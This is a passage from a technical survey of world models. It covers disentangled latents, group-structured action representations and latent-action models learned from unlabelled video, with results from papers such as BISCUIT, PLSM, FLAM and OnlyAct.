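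A second measure relies less on correlations. It trains one predictor on the whole latent, replaces a single coordinate with its average, and records how much worse the predictor does on each factor. This gives one score for how few factors each coordinate carries and another for how few coordinates carry each factor. On DoorKey, ACF scored 0.48 and 0.47, against 0.29 and 0.27 for GCL, so its advantage there looks more solid than it does from the probe results.

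The comparison with doing nothing is less clearly the source of the advantage. When Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues removed the ratio loss on DoorKey, the mean diagonal fell from 0.565 to 0.508, a drop too small to distinguish from the variation across five runs, and mixing between coordinates did not increase. Removing the forward loss cut the mean diagonal to 0.199. Combining the summed energies with the forward and inverse losses of an older method gave 0.486, while the older method alone scored 0.16 before correction. On this task, the summed energies seem to matter more than the ratio loss. A similar test on FourRooms would be more informative because ACF does much better than the alternatives there.

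### Planning in Taxi

To test whether the separated coordinates are useful, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues froze the encoders and trained new dynamics and reward models on the Taxi latents. One kind of dynamics model used the whole latent to predict every coordinate. The other first learned which coordinates each one depends on, then predicted it from only those. Two simple planners searched for good action sequences in each model.

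Models built on the true factors, supplied by an expert, earned the highest rewards. Models built on ACF's latent came second with both planners. The models that inferred dependencies did much better on ACF's latent than on the baselines' latents, as one would expect if its coordinates are closer to the true factors.

But ACF had only the third-lowest prediction error, behind the expert representation and GCL. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest that GCL may lose information the task requires. For example, a latent that omitted the passenger would be easier to predict but useless for delivering anyone. This makes prediction errors hard to compare across latents, so the planning result is better evidence, though it comes from one small environment.

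### When there is no way to do nothing

ACF needs an action that does not influence the world, as a baseline for what would have happened anyway. A robot can usually stand still, but a plane cannot stop in midair. The effect of an action must also appear in the next image. If a robot turns up a thermostat, the room warms over the next hour, and comparing successive images will miss the change. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues note that such delays are common in continuous control, which they leave to future work. They also assume that the images show every controllable factor, which rules out occlusion and invisible quantities such as battery charge.

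Like ACF, *DWM* (2026) compares acting with doing nothing. It defines the world's own effect as the latent change that would follow if the agent's current action were zero, and treats the rest of the change as the action's effect. A blocked move therefore has an effect of 0, whereas the dueling model of Li and colleagues makes it look like half a step. The method works only if a command of zero means doing nothing, but an arm that takes target positions as commands may move when given zero.

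### BISCUIT and on-off interactions

*BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) uses a different assumption to find separate variables. It assumes that at each moment the agent either interacts with a variable or doesn't, and that each variable has one pattern of behavior when the agent interacts with it and another when the agent doesn't. The model receives some record of the action, such as the position of a robot arm, but has to learn which variables the action affects. It uses the action and the previous latent to compute an on-off switch for each latent coordinate, then uses that switch to predict the coordinate's next value.

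The rotation example shows why this helps. Suppose there are two variables, and the average of each rises from 0 to 1 when the agent interacts with it. After a 45-degree rotation, the first new coordinate averages 0 when the agent touches neither variable or both, 0.71 when it touches only the first, and −0.71 when it touches only the second. An on-off switch allows only two averages, so the rotated description cannot fit the model.

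With more variables, constant shifts like these may not be enough. The identifiability theorem of Lippe and colleagues also requires that the effect of an interaction vary sufficiently, either with the variable's own value or with the previous state, and that no two variables always switch together. If the switches don't depend on the state, as few as $\lfloor\log_2 K\rfloor+2$ different actions are enough to tell $K$ variables apart, because each variable needs only a distinct pattern of on and off. That is four actions for six variables and five for nine, and BISCUIT recovered the variables in artificial tests with those numbers of actions.

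BISCUIT therefore doesn't need an action that affects each variable alone. If one button changes a lamp's power and color together and another changes only its power, the two variables have different patterns, even though no button changes the color alone. ACF's sparsity condition would fail for the first button. But a robot that can move left, move right or stay put gives its position three patterns of behavior, which violates BISCUIT's assumption but not ACF's. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues did not use BISCUIT as a baseline, so it isn't known how the two compare on the same task.

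Lippe and colleagues tested BISCUIT in more realistic scenes than ACF's, with strong results. In a simulated kitchen with 18 variables, its mean diagonal $R^2$ was 0.96, against 0.63 for the best alternative. It failed to separate a plate from an egg, probably because the agent can hold only one of them at a time and they can't occupy the same place. With a three-fingered robot touching a cube, it scored 0.97 against 0.32, even though a collision's effect depends on the finger's speed and direction, so it isn't really on-off. The cube's position, rotation and velocity count as a single variable in this score because the robot always affects them together.

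They also edited the kitchen latent by copying the coordinates for a lit stove and the microwave's state from one image into another. The decoder drew a raw egg on a burning stove, a scene the simulator never produces because it cooks eggs on a lit stove instantly. This is good evidence that the stove and the egg have separate coordinates, but the edit does not test whether the model would then predict that the egg cooks.

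### Separate coordinates without units

Both theorems leave the scale of each coordinate undetermined. A coordinate that tracks the robot's position might rise by 0.1 over the first metre and 0.3 over the second, and still count as perfectly identified. Someone who wants to use the model to predict what happens with the robot at exactly 1.5 metres therefore cannot tell which latent value to enter.

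In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) address this by setting one variable at a time to a verified value and fitting a reversible curve from the latent coordinate to that value. In a test with simulated dominoes, this calibration reduced the error in the predicted effects of interventions. But their encoder learns from images with labelled states, which determine from the start which coordinate stands for which domino. Without labels, a person would first have to work out what each coordinate tracks, and then measure it at enough places to correct the scale.

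## Latent spaces in which an action has the same effect everywhere

If the cells of a corridor have the codes 1, 2, 3, 4 from left to right, a step to the right always adds 1. If their codes are 3, 1, 4, 2 instead, the same step subtracts 2, then adds 3, then subtracts 2. Both codes identify every cell, so a large enough network could predict the next code perfectly from either. But with the scrambled code, the network has to learn the effect of "right" separately for each cell, and it can't predict the result in a cell where it has never seen the move. On a floor coded by $(x, y)$, "right" similarly adds $(1, 0)$ in every open cell.

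In *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture*, Chung, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a 10 × 10 grid with four actions. They coded each cell as a list of angles, so that a given action adds the same angles in every cell. After training on 80% of the 400 combinations of cell and action, the model correctly predicted the result of 87.5% of the unseen ones. Ordinary networks of three sizes learned all the training combinations but got at most 1.25% of the unseen ones right.

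Small errors in the angles still add up. The model was right 34.6% of the time after 20 steps, compared with 6.2% for the best ordinary network, but its accuracy fell to 1.8% after 100 steps. Replacing the latent with that of the nearest known cell every two steps raised the model's accuracy to 61.4% after 20 steps and 38.6% after 100. That correction requires a list of every possible state, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

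### Symmetry-based disentanglement

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement by how a latent changes. In its example, an object moves on a grid, reappearing on the opposite side when it leaves an edge, and its color moves around a ring of hues. These changes form a group, meaning that any two combine into another, doing nothing counts as a change, and every change has one that undoes it. The group splits into three independent parts, for horizontal position, vertical position and color.

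Let $f(w)$ be the latent for world state $w$, and let $g$ be a change. The definition first requires

$$f(g\cdot w)=g\cdot f(w),$$

which means that changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then making a matching change to the latent. The latent must also split into blocks, with each part of the group changing only its own block.

Any one-to-one code satisfies the equation, even a scrambled one, because the matching change in the latent can be a different jump in each cell. Higgins and colleagues also define a stricter, linear version, in which each change multiplies the latent by one fixed matrix. For a row of $N$ cells that wraps around, they represent position as a point on a circle. A step to the right then rotates the point by $1/N$ of a turn, even across the edge, where the plain coordinate $x$ would drop by $N-1$.

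Some changes cannot have separate blocks because their order matters. For example, rotating an object a quarter turn about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order, so the definition keeps all three-dimensional rotations in one block.

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) proved in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* that still images are not enough to learn such a representation. Suppose a button changes the agent's color from red to green to blue in one world, and from red to blue to green in another. Both worlds can produce the same still images, so only recorded transitions show what the button does. The proof doesn't rule out an encoder learning something useful from still images. In their experiment, an encoder trained on still images recovered the agent's two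 coordinates, and a second network then learned from transitions how each action changed them.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also showed that the linear version needs four numbers for a wrapping floor, though two are enough to describe the agent's position. If a single number represented one direction, a linear map could only multiply it by a constant at each step. A full lap must return the number to its starting value, so the constant would have to be 1 or −1, and the number could distinguish at most two cells. Each of the floor's two directions therefore needs two numbers, which represent the position as a point on a circle.

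A collapsed encoder satisfies even the linear definition. Ivashkov and colleagues therefore discuss a stronger requirement, that the action can be recovered from the latents before and after it.

### The Parsimonious Latent Space Model

Saanum, Dayan and Schulz (2024), in *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models*, do not require actions to form a group. Their Parsimonious Latent Space Model (PLSM) predicts the change $\tilde\Delta_t$ that an action makes to the latent $z_t$, and aims to reduce the information that the latent and the change share once the action is known:

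$$I(z_t;\tilde\Delta_t\mid a_t)=H[\tilde\Delta_t\mid a_t]-H[\tilde\Delta_t\mid z_t,a_t].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in any of ten cells in a corridor with a wall at the right end. If the cells are coded 1 to 10, "right" adds 1 to the code in nine cells and 0 in the last, and the shared information is 0.47 bits. If "right" instead changes the code by a different amount in every cell, the shared information is 3.3 bits. The penalty therefore favors the regular code but still allows the exception at the wall.

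Saanum and colleagues approximate this penalty with a "query" network, which turns the latent and the action into a vector $h_t=f(z_t,a_t)$. A second network $d$ predicts the change from $h_t$ and the action. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\|e(s_{t+1})-(z_t+d(h_t,a_t))\|^2+\beta\|h_t\|^2,$$

where $e$ is the encoder and $s_{t+1}$ the next observation. The current latent can influence the predicted change only through $h_t$, so shrinking $h_t$ pushes the model towards predicting the same change everywhere. The latent itself can still record an object's exact position. The loss needs help to avoid collapse, so they combine it either with a contrastive term or with a slowly updated copy of the encoder that supplies the targets.

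A small $h_t$ could still carry a lot of information if the next layer amplified it, but Saanum and colleagues found that this layer's weights were mostly no larger than in an unpenalised model. Probes also recovered the objects' positions, sizes and orientations much less accurately from $h_t$ than from $z_t$. Penalising $z_t$ directly gave substantially worse predictions on the three data sets they tried.

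### Rollouts, new scenes and control

The clearest gains came in two simulated worlds with nine movable objects, where each action pushes one object in one of four directions. Saanum and colleagues counted how often the predicted latent was closest to the true one among all the candidates in the test set. PLSM was nearly perfect even after ten steps, and it beat the same contrastive model without the penalty on five of six data sets. Both models did worse when tested on scenes with fewer objects, but PLSM kept an advantage. With heavy noise added to images of four moving shapes, its accuracy after ten steps was almost 60%, against less than 50% without the penalty.

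They also tried the penalty on a model that already gives each object its own part of the latent. Accuracy at ten steps rose from 97.45% to 99.05%, little more than one standard error. Separating the objects may already provide most of the benefit.

Adding the penalty to TD-MPC, an agent that plans in a learned latent space, clearly improved its performance on four of five simulated movement tasks. Another agent improved considerably on some of the harder tasks in which an irrelevant video played behind the simulated body.

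The results on 26 Atari games are weaker than the average suggests. Mean performance rose from 61.5% to 67.1% of the human level, but only because of one game, UpNDown, whose score rose from 10,859 to 29,572. That gain added 6.4 points to the average, which would otherwise have fallen by about a point. Saanum and colleagues' score table shows lower scores in 16 of the 26 games.

### Walls, contacts and an engine that is off

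An action's effect can depend on the state. For example, pressing the accelerator does nothing when the engine is off, and a game character facing a wall stays put. PLSM can represent such exceptions by letting $h_t$ indicate that the way is blocked. In a small grid with a wall in the middle, the penalised model arranged the cells more regularly than an unpenalised one, whose map was warped.

However, a strong penalty could suppress rare exceptions. Suppose pressing the accelerator changes the latent by 1, except in the 1% of training examples where the engine is off and the latent doesn't change. A model that always predicts a change of 0.99 has an average squared error of only 0.0099. If the penalty for signalling the exception through $h_t$ is larger than the error this removes, training will favor a model that ignores the exception. A rare contact, such as a collision, can matter a great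 deal.

The right value of $\beta$ varies between tasks. Saanum and colleagues used 0.1 for most of the movement tasks but 0.001 for a walking humanoid, and weaker penalties generally worked better in Boxing, where the opponent's movements are hard to predict. The penalty didn't improve predictions in Pong, where much of the scene is outside the player's control. A hybrid that penalised only half of the latent gave the best predictions in the Atari games, which fits Kooi and colleagues' reasons for giving uncontrollable features their own block.

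A strict group allows no exceptions. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, counted the different effects that sequences of moves can have in a wrapping 2 × 2 grid. There are four, and they form a group. Adding one wall raises the number to 26, and the effects no longer form a group, because "left" doesn't always undo "right". An agent with a wall on its right stays still when it tries to go right, then moves when it goes left. In another of their examples, the agent can eat an item, which no later action undoes.

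### Lie actions and later work

Hayashi, Koyama and Guerreiro (2025), in *Inter-Environmental World Modeling for Continuous and Compositional Dynamics*, keep the group structure but let the size of an action's effect depend on the scene. Their method, World modeling through Lie Action (WLA), is named after Lie groups, whose members vary continuously, like rotations by any angle. The encoder divides a scene into slots, each meant to hold one object, and divides each slot into pairs of numbers. Every transition rotates each pair by an angle $\Theta$ and scales it by $e^{\Lambda}$:

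$$M=e^{\Lambda}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\Theta&-\sin\Theta\\ \sin\Theta&\cos\Theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

A network infers the angles and scales from successive frames, so the main training needs no record of actions. A second network then learns from labelled examples which angles and scales each command produces. This network also receives the past frames, so the command "right" can produce a rotation in open space and no change at a wall. WLA therefore handles exceptions easily, but it doesn't require a command to have the same effect everywhere.

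Because the transitions are continuous, the model can also predict part of a step. After training on video at one frame per second, it filled in the motion at eight frames per second.

Hayashi and colleagues compared WLA with Genie, a video model that also infers unrecorded actions, by measuring how much more accurate the predicted frame was with the true action than with a random one. Across eight games, the difference ranged from 0.29 to 9.03 decibels for WLA and from −0.24 to 0.48 for Genie. Genie's predictions thus barely depended on the actions, which makes it a weak baseline. Hayashi and colleagues used an open-source reimplementation of Genie, added action labels, and trained one model on all the games, whereas the original work trained a separate model for each environment. On videos of a humanoid robot, the gap between the models was smaller, with WLA at 1.13 decibels and Genie at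 0.78, and Genie's individual frames were slightly more accurate.

WLA's rotations and scalings give the same result in any order, but a robot that turns and then rolls forward ends up somewhere different from one that rolls forward first. The network that interprets commands can compensate because it takes past frames as input, though the latent structure doesn't represent the effect of order. The method also assumes a world without randomness.

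*World Models as Group Actions* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses group structure to test video models for robot navigation. A zero action should leave the view unchanged, a movement followed by its reverse should return to the start, and the same movement should end in the same place however it is divided into steps. NWM, a recent navigation model, produced convincing video but failed all three tests. Penalising these failures in the latent space during training reduced its combined error only from 1.73 to 1.50. A model that ignored every action and showed a frozen picture would pass all three tests, so a good score means little without evidence that actions have the right effects.

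The training penalty is also only approximately correct, because it adds up forward movement and turning separately. A robot that rolls forward 1 m and then turns left 90 degrees ends up about 0.38 m from where it would be if it had rolled 0.5 m and turned left 45 degrees, twice, even though the totals are the same. Wang and colleagues limit the problem by applying the penalty to short segments.

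The methods described so far assume some structure in advance. *MIRROR* (2026) tries to discover symmetries in recorded robot data. It learns separate codes for observations and actions, in which fixed matrices carry out the transformations.

### Easier to predict or easier to read?

If an action has the same effect everywhere, the latent can have a consistent scale, which the identifiability theorems for ACF and BISCUIT do not provide. For example, if every one-metre step has to add the same amount to the latent, a person can measure distance in it by counting steps.

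In a simple example from *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (Delliaux, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2025), an agent moves around a ring of seven cells, and its latent is a single angle. The model learned that each step adds $2\pi/7$, so a person can read off the length of the ring and the distance between two positions. The latent is this easy to read partly because Delliaux and colleagues supplied some of its structure. They chose a circular latent in advance, and to combine symmetric features with others, they also specify which coordinates each action leaves unchanged.

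Regularity doesn't guarantee that neighboring cells have neighboring latents. Repeated steps of $4\pi/7$ would also visit all seven cells before returning to the start, and would allow equally exact predictions, but they would put the cells in a different order around the circle. Delliaux and colleagues add a penalty on large steps, which discourages such solutions.

Giving an action the same effect everywhere also doesn't determine the axes of the latent space. PLSM's loss, like LeWorldModel's, allows the whole latent to be rotated, which mixes the coordinates but leaves each action's effect just as regular. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues saw this kind of mixing when they let each action's matrix take any form instead of restricting it to one block. The effects were still linear, but the horizontal and vertical positions no longer had separate coordinates.

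There is little evidence that these latents are easier to interpret. Chung and colleagues call their model interpretable and show a plot in which its latents reproduce the layout of the grid, while an ordinary network's do not. Saanum and colleagues' probes recovered the objects' properties accurately from PLSM's latent, but they report no equivalent test on the model without the penalty, so the penalty may not have helped.

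PLSM's query vector, $h_t$, may be more useful to a person than its latent. When an action affected only one object, probes recovered that object's properties from $h_t$ more accurately than average. A person could use $h_t$ to investigate what an action's predicted effect depends on, for example by checking whether $h_t$ changes when the robot reaches a wall.

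## Inferring actions from video that has no action labels

A latent-action model learns from video without recorded actions by training two networks together. The inverse model compresses two successive frames, $o$ and $o'$, into a small code $z$, the latent action. The forward model then rebuilds the second frame from the first frame and the code:

$$z=\psi_{\mathrm{inv}}(o,o'),\qquad \hat o'=\psi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(o,z),\qquad \mathcal L=\|\hat o'-o'\|^2.$$

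The forward model can copy the unchanged parts of the first frame, so the code only has to supply the change. If the code were large, the inverse model could encode the whole second frame in it. Designers therefore limit the code to a few numbers, penalise the information it carries, or have the inverse model select it from a short list.

When an inverse model is trained to predict recorded actions, encoding a television playing in the background does not help it. A latent-action model is trained to reconstruct the whole next frame, including the television's picture. Its forward model can get information about that frame only through the latent code, so training favors codes that capture changes on the screen as well as the agent's actions. Most problems with latent actions come from this difference in training.

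*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of such a bottleneck back to Rybkin and colleagues (2018). Several early versions also required training a policy or a recurrent network at the same time. Schmidt and Jiang's LAPO (2023) reduced the method to the two networks above, and Google DeepMind's Genie (2024) used a similar design with a short list of codes. Researchers still disagree about whether to use such a list. Nikulin and colleagues (2025) found that continuous codes with a wider bottleneck made the real actions easier to predict and led to better policies.

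According to *OnlyAct* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), current video world models get their actions in one of two ways. Some train on recorded commands, such as controller inputs or camera paths, which give precise control but tie the model to one kind of environment. Others infer action codes from video and later use a small labelled data set to learn which code corresponds to which real command. The codes can also serve as substitute labels for training a policy by imitation.

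### When the background varies more than the action

To find out what the code contains, Zhang and colleagues replaced both networks with linear maps. They write the next observation as $o'=o+q+\epsilon$, where $q$ is the change caused by the agent's action and $\epsilon$ is every other change. The inverse model computes $z=Co+Do'$, and the forward model computes $\hat o'=Ao+Bz$. If neither kind of change is correlated with the present observation, the loss reduces to

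$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\|(BD-I)(q+\epsilon)\|^2.$$

The matrix $BD$ can preserve only as many directions as the code has numbers. The error is smallest when these are the principal components of $q+\epsilon$, the directions in which it varies most, regardless of whether the variation comes from $q$ or $\epsilon$.

Suppose the action changes the observation along one direction with variance 1, the television changes it along another with variance 4, and the code is a single number. Recording the action leaves an average squared error of 4, while recording the television leaves an error of 1, so training favors recording the television. If the television's changes were 0.4 times as large, their variance would be $4\times0.4^2=0.64$, and training would favor recording the action because that would leave the smaller error.

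Zhang and colleagues simulated this with an eight-number action and eight numbers controlled by other agents. When the other agents' effects had half the amplitude of the action's, the code recorded the action first, and eight numbers was the ideal length. When the other agents' effects had twice the amplitude of the action's, the code recorded those effects first. A longer code could also record the action, but no length excluded the other agents. Sensor noise was much less harmful because it adds the same variance in every direction, which doesn't change how the directions rank by variance.

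How much the code reveals about an action also depends on how predictable the agent is. If a driver always brakes at red lights, the forward model can learn to predict from the first frame that the car will slow down, so the code need not record the braking. In the simulations, the code contained less information about the action as the policy became more deterministic.

The loss also doesn't fully determine what the code represents. If a robot moves from 5 m to 6 m, the code could be 1, the length of the step, which the forward model adds to 5. It could also be 6, the new position, in which case the forward model doesn't need the first frame. Both codes allow perfect predictions, but only the first is the same for a 1 m step from any starting position.

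An earlier system, IGOR, reduces this ambiguity by cropping the frames differently for the inverse model and the forward model. Suppose the robot appears to move from 7 m to 8 m in the inverse model's frames and from 12 m to 13 m in the forward model's. A code of 8 doesn't help predict 13, but a code of 1 does. Zhang and colleagues proved that random shifts of this kind force the linear model to encode only the change. The shifts don't help the model distinguish the agent's changes from the television's.

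### How the next background gets into the code

In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) extended the linear analysis to the exogenous block model, in which the background evolves independently of the agent. They proved that if the background's changes vary in every direction of the observation space, a code that minimises the reconstruction loss must contain information about the next background.

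The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best code contained no such information. The forward model would then miss every unpredictable change in the background, including the part in the directions the code can influence. An inverse model that adjusted the code to supply that part would reduce the error, so the original code could not have been the best.

The theorem shows that some information leaks, though the amount could be small. It is consistent with the simulation in which an eight-number code recorded the action and left out the weaker agents, because the theorem applies only when the other agents' effects cover every direction, and in that simulation they did not.

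Lee and colleagues tested for leakage in practice using LAPA, a latent-action model for robots, and video in which software had replaced the robot's body with that of a different robot making the same movement. They gave the inverse model an unedited first frame and a second frame showing the other robot, then had the forward model continue from the same first frame using the resulting code. If the code carried only the movement, the forward model should have produced the original robot in its new position.

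The output looked like the other robot instead. Its match to the true next frame was 7.3 decibels worse than in ordinary reconstruction, or roughly five times the squared pixel error. Its match to the swapped frame was only 1.9 decibels worse than when both frames showed the other robot, or about one and a half times the squared error.

The test is persuasive evidence that the code can carry appearance from the future frame. It is weaker evidence of how much appearance the code carries in ordinary video, where the robot's body stays the same between frames and the forward model can copy its appearance from the first frame. The test also swapped only the robot, although the theory treats both the robot and the scenery as exogenous.

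### Noise-robust encoders, action labels and swapped codes

Lee and colleagues show that the average squared size of the background's contribution equals how often the background changes multiplied by how strongly the encoder responds when it does. A designer has little control over how often a television's picture changes, but can choose an encoder that responds less to it. In the earlier example, an encoder that shrank the television's effect to 0.4 times its amplitude would be enough to make the code record the action. In raw pixels, a large screen can easily produce more variance than a small gripper. Features from DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, often respond more to objects and less to the background.

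Another remedy is to train a small predictor to recover the action from the code whenever a label is available. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, labels on 1% of the data were enough to make the code represent the action despite strong interference. Optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves, can serve as a substitute label. If one linear predictor recovers the same action from two codes inferred in different scenes, the codes must agree in every direction the predictor uses. They can still differ in other directions, so a seven-number action label can't make all of a 32-number code consistent.

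The third remedy needs recordings of the same movement against different backgrounds. The inverse model infers a code from one recording, and the forward model has to use that code to predict the next frame of the other. If the television with variance 4 is replaced by two televisions in different rooms showing unrelated programmes, the code from one room contains no information about the other room's television. Encoding the television therefore no longer reduces the error, but encoding the action still does. Filming one robot with two cameras is an easy way to get suitable pairs, but if both cameras can see the same television, the code can presumably still encode it.

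Lee and colleagues trained LAPA's latent-action model from scratch on real robot video with each remedy and repeated the swap test. In the table, an error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average movement, and higher decibel values mean a closer match.

| Training | Error in recovering the arm's movement | Match to true next frame (dB) | Match to swapped frame (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
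| Reconstruction only | 0.419 | 20.46 | 21.15 |
| With action labels | 0.120 | 22.76 | 18.81 |
| With swapped codes | 0.359 | 22.27 | 19.09 |
| With DINOv2 features | 0.315 | 22.56 | 19.20 |

With every remedy, the output matched the true frame better than the swapped one. The low error with action labels is unsurprising because that model was trained to predict the action. The DINOv2 result is more informative because nothing in that model's training resembled either test. No model recovered the arm's rotation or the gripper's opening better than guessing the average would, so even the improved codes missed much of what a robot needs to do.

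The remedies also helped with control. In a simulated running task with shifting colors and camera angles, policies trained through the codes had a normalised score of 0.05 when the codes were learned by reconstruction alone, and between 0.15 and 0.18 when a remedy was added.

### A separate code for each moving thing

A single code becomes unwieldy when many things move at once. If each of four agents has five possible moves, the code has to distinguish $5^4=625$ combinations. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Latent Action World Models*, divide the scene into slots and infer a separate code for each. Their model, FLAM, uses the same inverse and forward models for every slot:

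$$a_t^i=\psi_{\mathrm{inv}}(s_t^{1:K},s_{t+1}^i),\qquad \hat s_{t+1}^i=\psi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(s_t^{1:K},a_t^i).$$

Here $s_t^i$ is slot $i$ at time $t$, and $K$ is the number of slots. The inverse model takes as input all the present slots but only one slot from the next time step. The forward model also receives all the present slots, so it can predict that a passenger will move with the car, and the passenger's code need not record that movement.

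The slots learn to follow things that move independently, whatever they look like. When two of four agents in a grid world always made the same moves, FLAM with three slots put both in one slot. When all four moved independently and FLAM had four slots, each agent mostly got its own slot. FLAM scored 0.91 out of 1 for this separation, compared with 0.85 for the better of two models that learn objects from their appearance. Giving FLAM 16 slots for four agents did no harm, but giving it two made its predictions worse.

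On four simulated data sets and one of real driving, FLAM's predictions over ten steps were generally as good as or better than those of the other latent-action models. On the grid world they scored 56.5 decibels, compared with 33.9 for the version of Genie in the same comparison. FLAM also beat a world model that received recorded actions. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the recordings, which in three of the games include only the player's actions, not the enemies'.

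That comparison also favors FLAM because its inverse model inferred the codes from the true future frames during the test, so any leakage from those frames would have improved its score. Accuracy on such a test is weak evidence that a person could steer the model. The main evidence for steering is a set of examples in which someone chose an object and sampled codes for it while the other objects kept their original codes.

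Policy learning gives a more independent test of the codes. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 labelled frames to learn how codes correspond to actions, then automatically labelled a million frames of expert play. A policy trained to imitate those labels scored 8.8 in the game Bigfish and 9.1 in Starpilot, while one trained only on the 10,000 labelled frames scored 3.6 and 6.4. With 1,000 labelled frames, the benefit was small in Bigfish and absent in Starpilot.

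FLAM does not determine which slot is the agent. In a video of the living room, the robot and a dog could each have a slot with a useful code, and someone would have to specify which slot is the robot's.

### Taking codes from pretrained video models

Several methods from autumn 2026 start with a network pretrained on a large amount of video. OnlyAct, by Li and colleagues, uses the encoder of V-JEPA 2, which was pretrained on varied video. The encoder takes two frames together and produces a code of 640 numbers. OnlyAct has no narrow bottleneck and does not reconstruct the second frame.

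Training makes the codes of frame pairs more similar when the pairs show the same movement in different scenes. To create a matching pair, the method uses optical flow to find the moving region, cuts it out of both frames and pastes it onto another background. Training also makes the codes of pairs from different moments of one video less similar, since those pairs share a scene but probably show different movements. If the camera is moving, the method can't swap the background this way, so it only changes the colors and lighting.

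This should remove still scenery from the code, but it counts anything that moves as part of the action. If a dog crosses the room while the robot rolls forward, the cut-out will probably contain both.

A linear probe recovered real actions from OnlyAct's codes with an average $R^2$ of 0.490 on 12 data sets. The average was 0.347 for V-JEPA 2 without the extra training and 0.211 for DreamDojo, the better of two latent-action models retrained on the same video. A decoder trained to redraw the second frame from the code did about as badly with OnlyAct as with the two latent-action models, so OnlyAct's codes contain more information about actions but not much more about the scene.

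Li and colleagues then trained the same video world model with each kind of code. They applied the codes from one clip to a different starting frame and measured how closely the direction of motion in the generated video matched that in the source clip. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Test clips | No action | AdaWorld | DreamDojo | OnlyAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
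| LIBERO (robot) | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.803 | 0.917 |
| RLBench (robot) | −0.054 | −0.109 | 0.572 | 0.686 |
| SpatialVID (moving camera) | −0.188 | −0.274 | 0.480 | 0.608 |
| nuScenes (driving), first set | −0.092 | −0.142 | 0.574 | 0.659 |
| nuScenes (driving), second set | 0.398 | 0.432 | 0.571 | 0.603 |

OnlyAct has the highest score throughout, though a score of 0.6 corresponds to a direction about 53 degrees off. On the second driving set, a model with no action already scores 0.398, probably because most cars move forward.

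The most direct test of control came after fine-tuning on a small set of labelled actions. A classifier was used to identify the commanded action from the generated frame, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right. Its accuracy was 90.1% in the DMLab maze game, 82.1% in Minecraft and 76.7% in simulated houses. With DreamDojo's codes, it was 86.3%, 78.7% and 74.9%. In the simulated houses, the classifier was only 78.7% accurate on real frames, so there was little room for improvement. These results show that the model usually generates the commanded action, but not that it predicts the right consequences, such as stopping at a wall.

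*World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents Native LAM, which uses a single pretrained video generator as both the inverse and the forward model. In one mode, the generator uses extra inputs called registers to turn a clip into a code of 32 vectors with 128 numbers each. In the other, it regenerates the clip from its first frame and the code.

A pretrained generator can already predict a likely future from the first frame, so it may learn to ignore the code. To prevent this, Li and colleagues pair each clip with a copy that has the same first frame but different timing, such as a pause or a change of speed. The generator has to reproduce both versions from the same random noise, so only the code can determine which one it produces.

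A clip of a robot arm grasping a tissue showed the effect. After 2,000 training steps without the pairs, the generated arm reached for a nearby cup, even when the code came from a motionless copy of the clip. After 2,000 steps with the pairs, the code from the motionless copy produced a motionless arm, but the code from the original clip still made the arm reach for the cup. After 13,000 steps, the arm's motion matched the source clip for both codes. The pairs are less likely to separate the agent from its surroundings, since pausing a clip also pauses any television in it.

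Native LAM's codes transferred convincingly between robots, and from a human hand to a robot, but Li and colleagues support this only with examples. An image generator made the new starting frames from the originals and kept the initial layout, which makes the transfer easier. Two of the 46 training sources also supplied recorded actions, and the paper leaves studying their contribution to future work.

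Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of action labels in *DreamX*. Their method also reads codes from a pretrained video generator, but it uses one adapted copy of the generator to infer the codes and another to regenerate the video. On the LARY benchmark, removing the labels increased the error in recovering robot movements only from 0.23 to 0.24, and accuracy in classifying actions rose slightly, from 64.8% to 65.3%. DreamX still has some human help without the labels, because its encoder also receives a written instruction.

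Another test compared videos of actions transferred from human hands to robots with real recordings of a robot doing the same thing. DreamX's videos scored 26.5 decibels for similarity to the recordings, compared with 23.0 for AdaWorld and 22.5 for VideoWorld 2. Part of that gap probably reflects image quality, since AdaWorld's pictures degraded badly on this data. Changing the codes while keeping the first frame and the random noise fixed gives more specific evidence about them. Setting the codes to zero removed most of the motion, and perturbing them disrupted a grasp but left the scenery largely intact.

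DreamX and Native LAM each report the best results on LARY, but their scores are not comparable. The same baseline, DiLA, has an average error of 0.38 in one paper and 0.63 in the other.

### One set of codes for many domains

*OneLA* (2026) describes a single model that learns codes of 32 numbers from 1.79 million clips of games, navigation, driving and robots. Each number sets the strength of one learned direction of change. These directions always have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Small additional networks translate keyboard presses, driving paths or robot commands into the same codes.

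The study tested transfer without a matching recording by moving the motion from a source clip to a new scene and back. Across 40 round trips, rotation error was about 25% lower and translation error about 15% lower than with OLaF, the best alternative. This test measures consistency more than correctness, because the return transfer can undo a distortion introduced by the first.

The codes also made unlabelled video more useful. When the world model received inferred codes instead of zeros for its unlabelled clips, its rotation error on one benchmark fell from 0.665 to 0.553, and its match to real driving video rose from 13.65 to 16.13 decibels. These tests used real commands, so leakage from the future frame cannot explain the improvement. On robot video, however, OLaF was still slightly better.

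### What a code appears to mean
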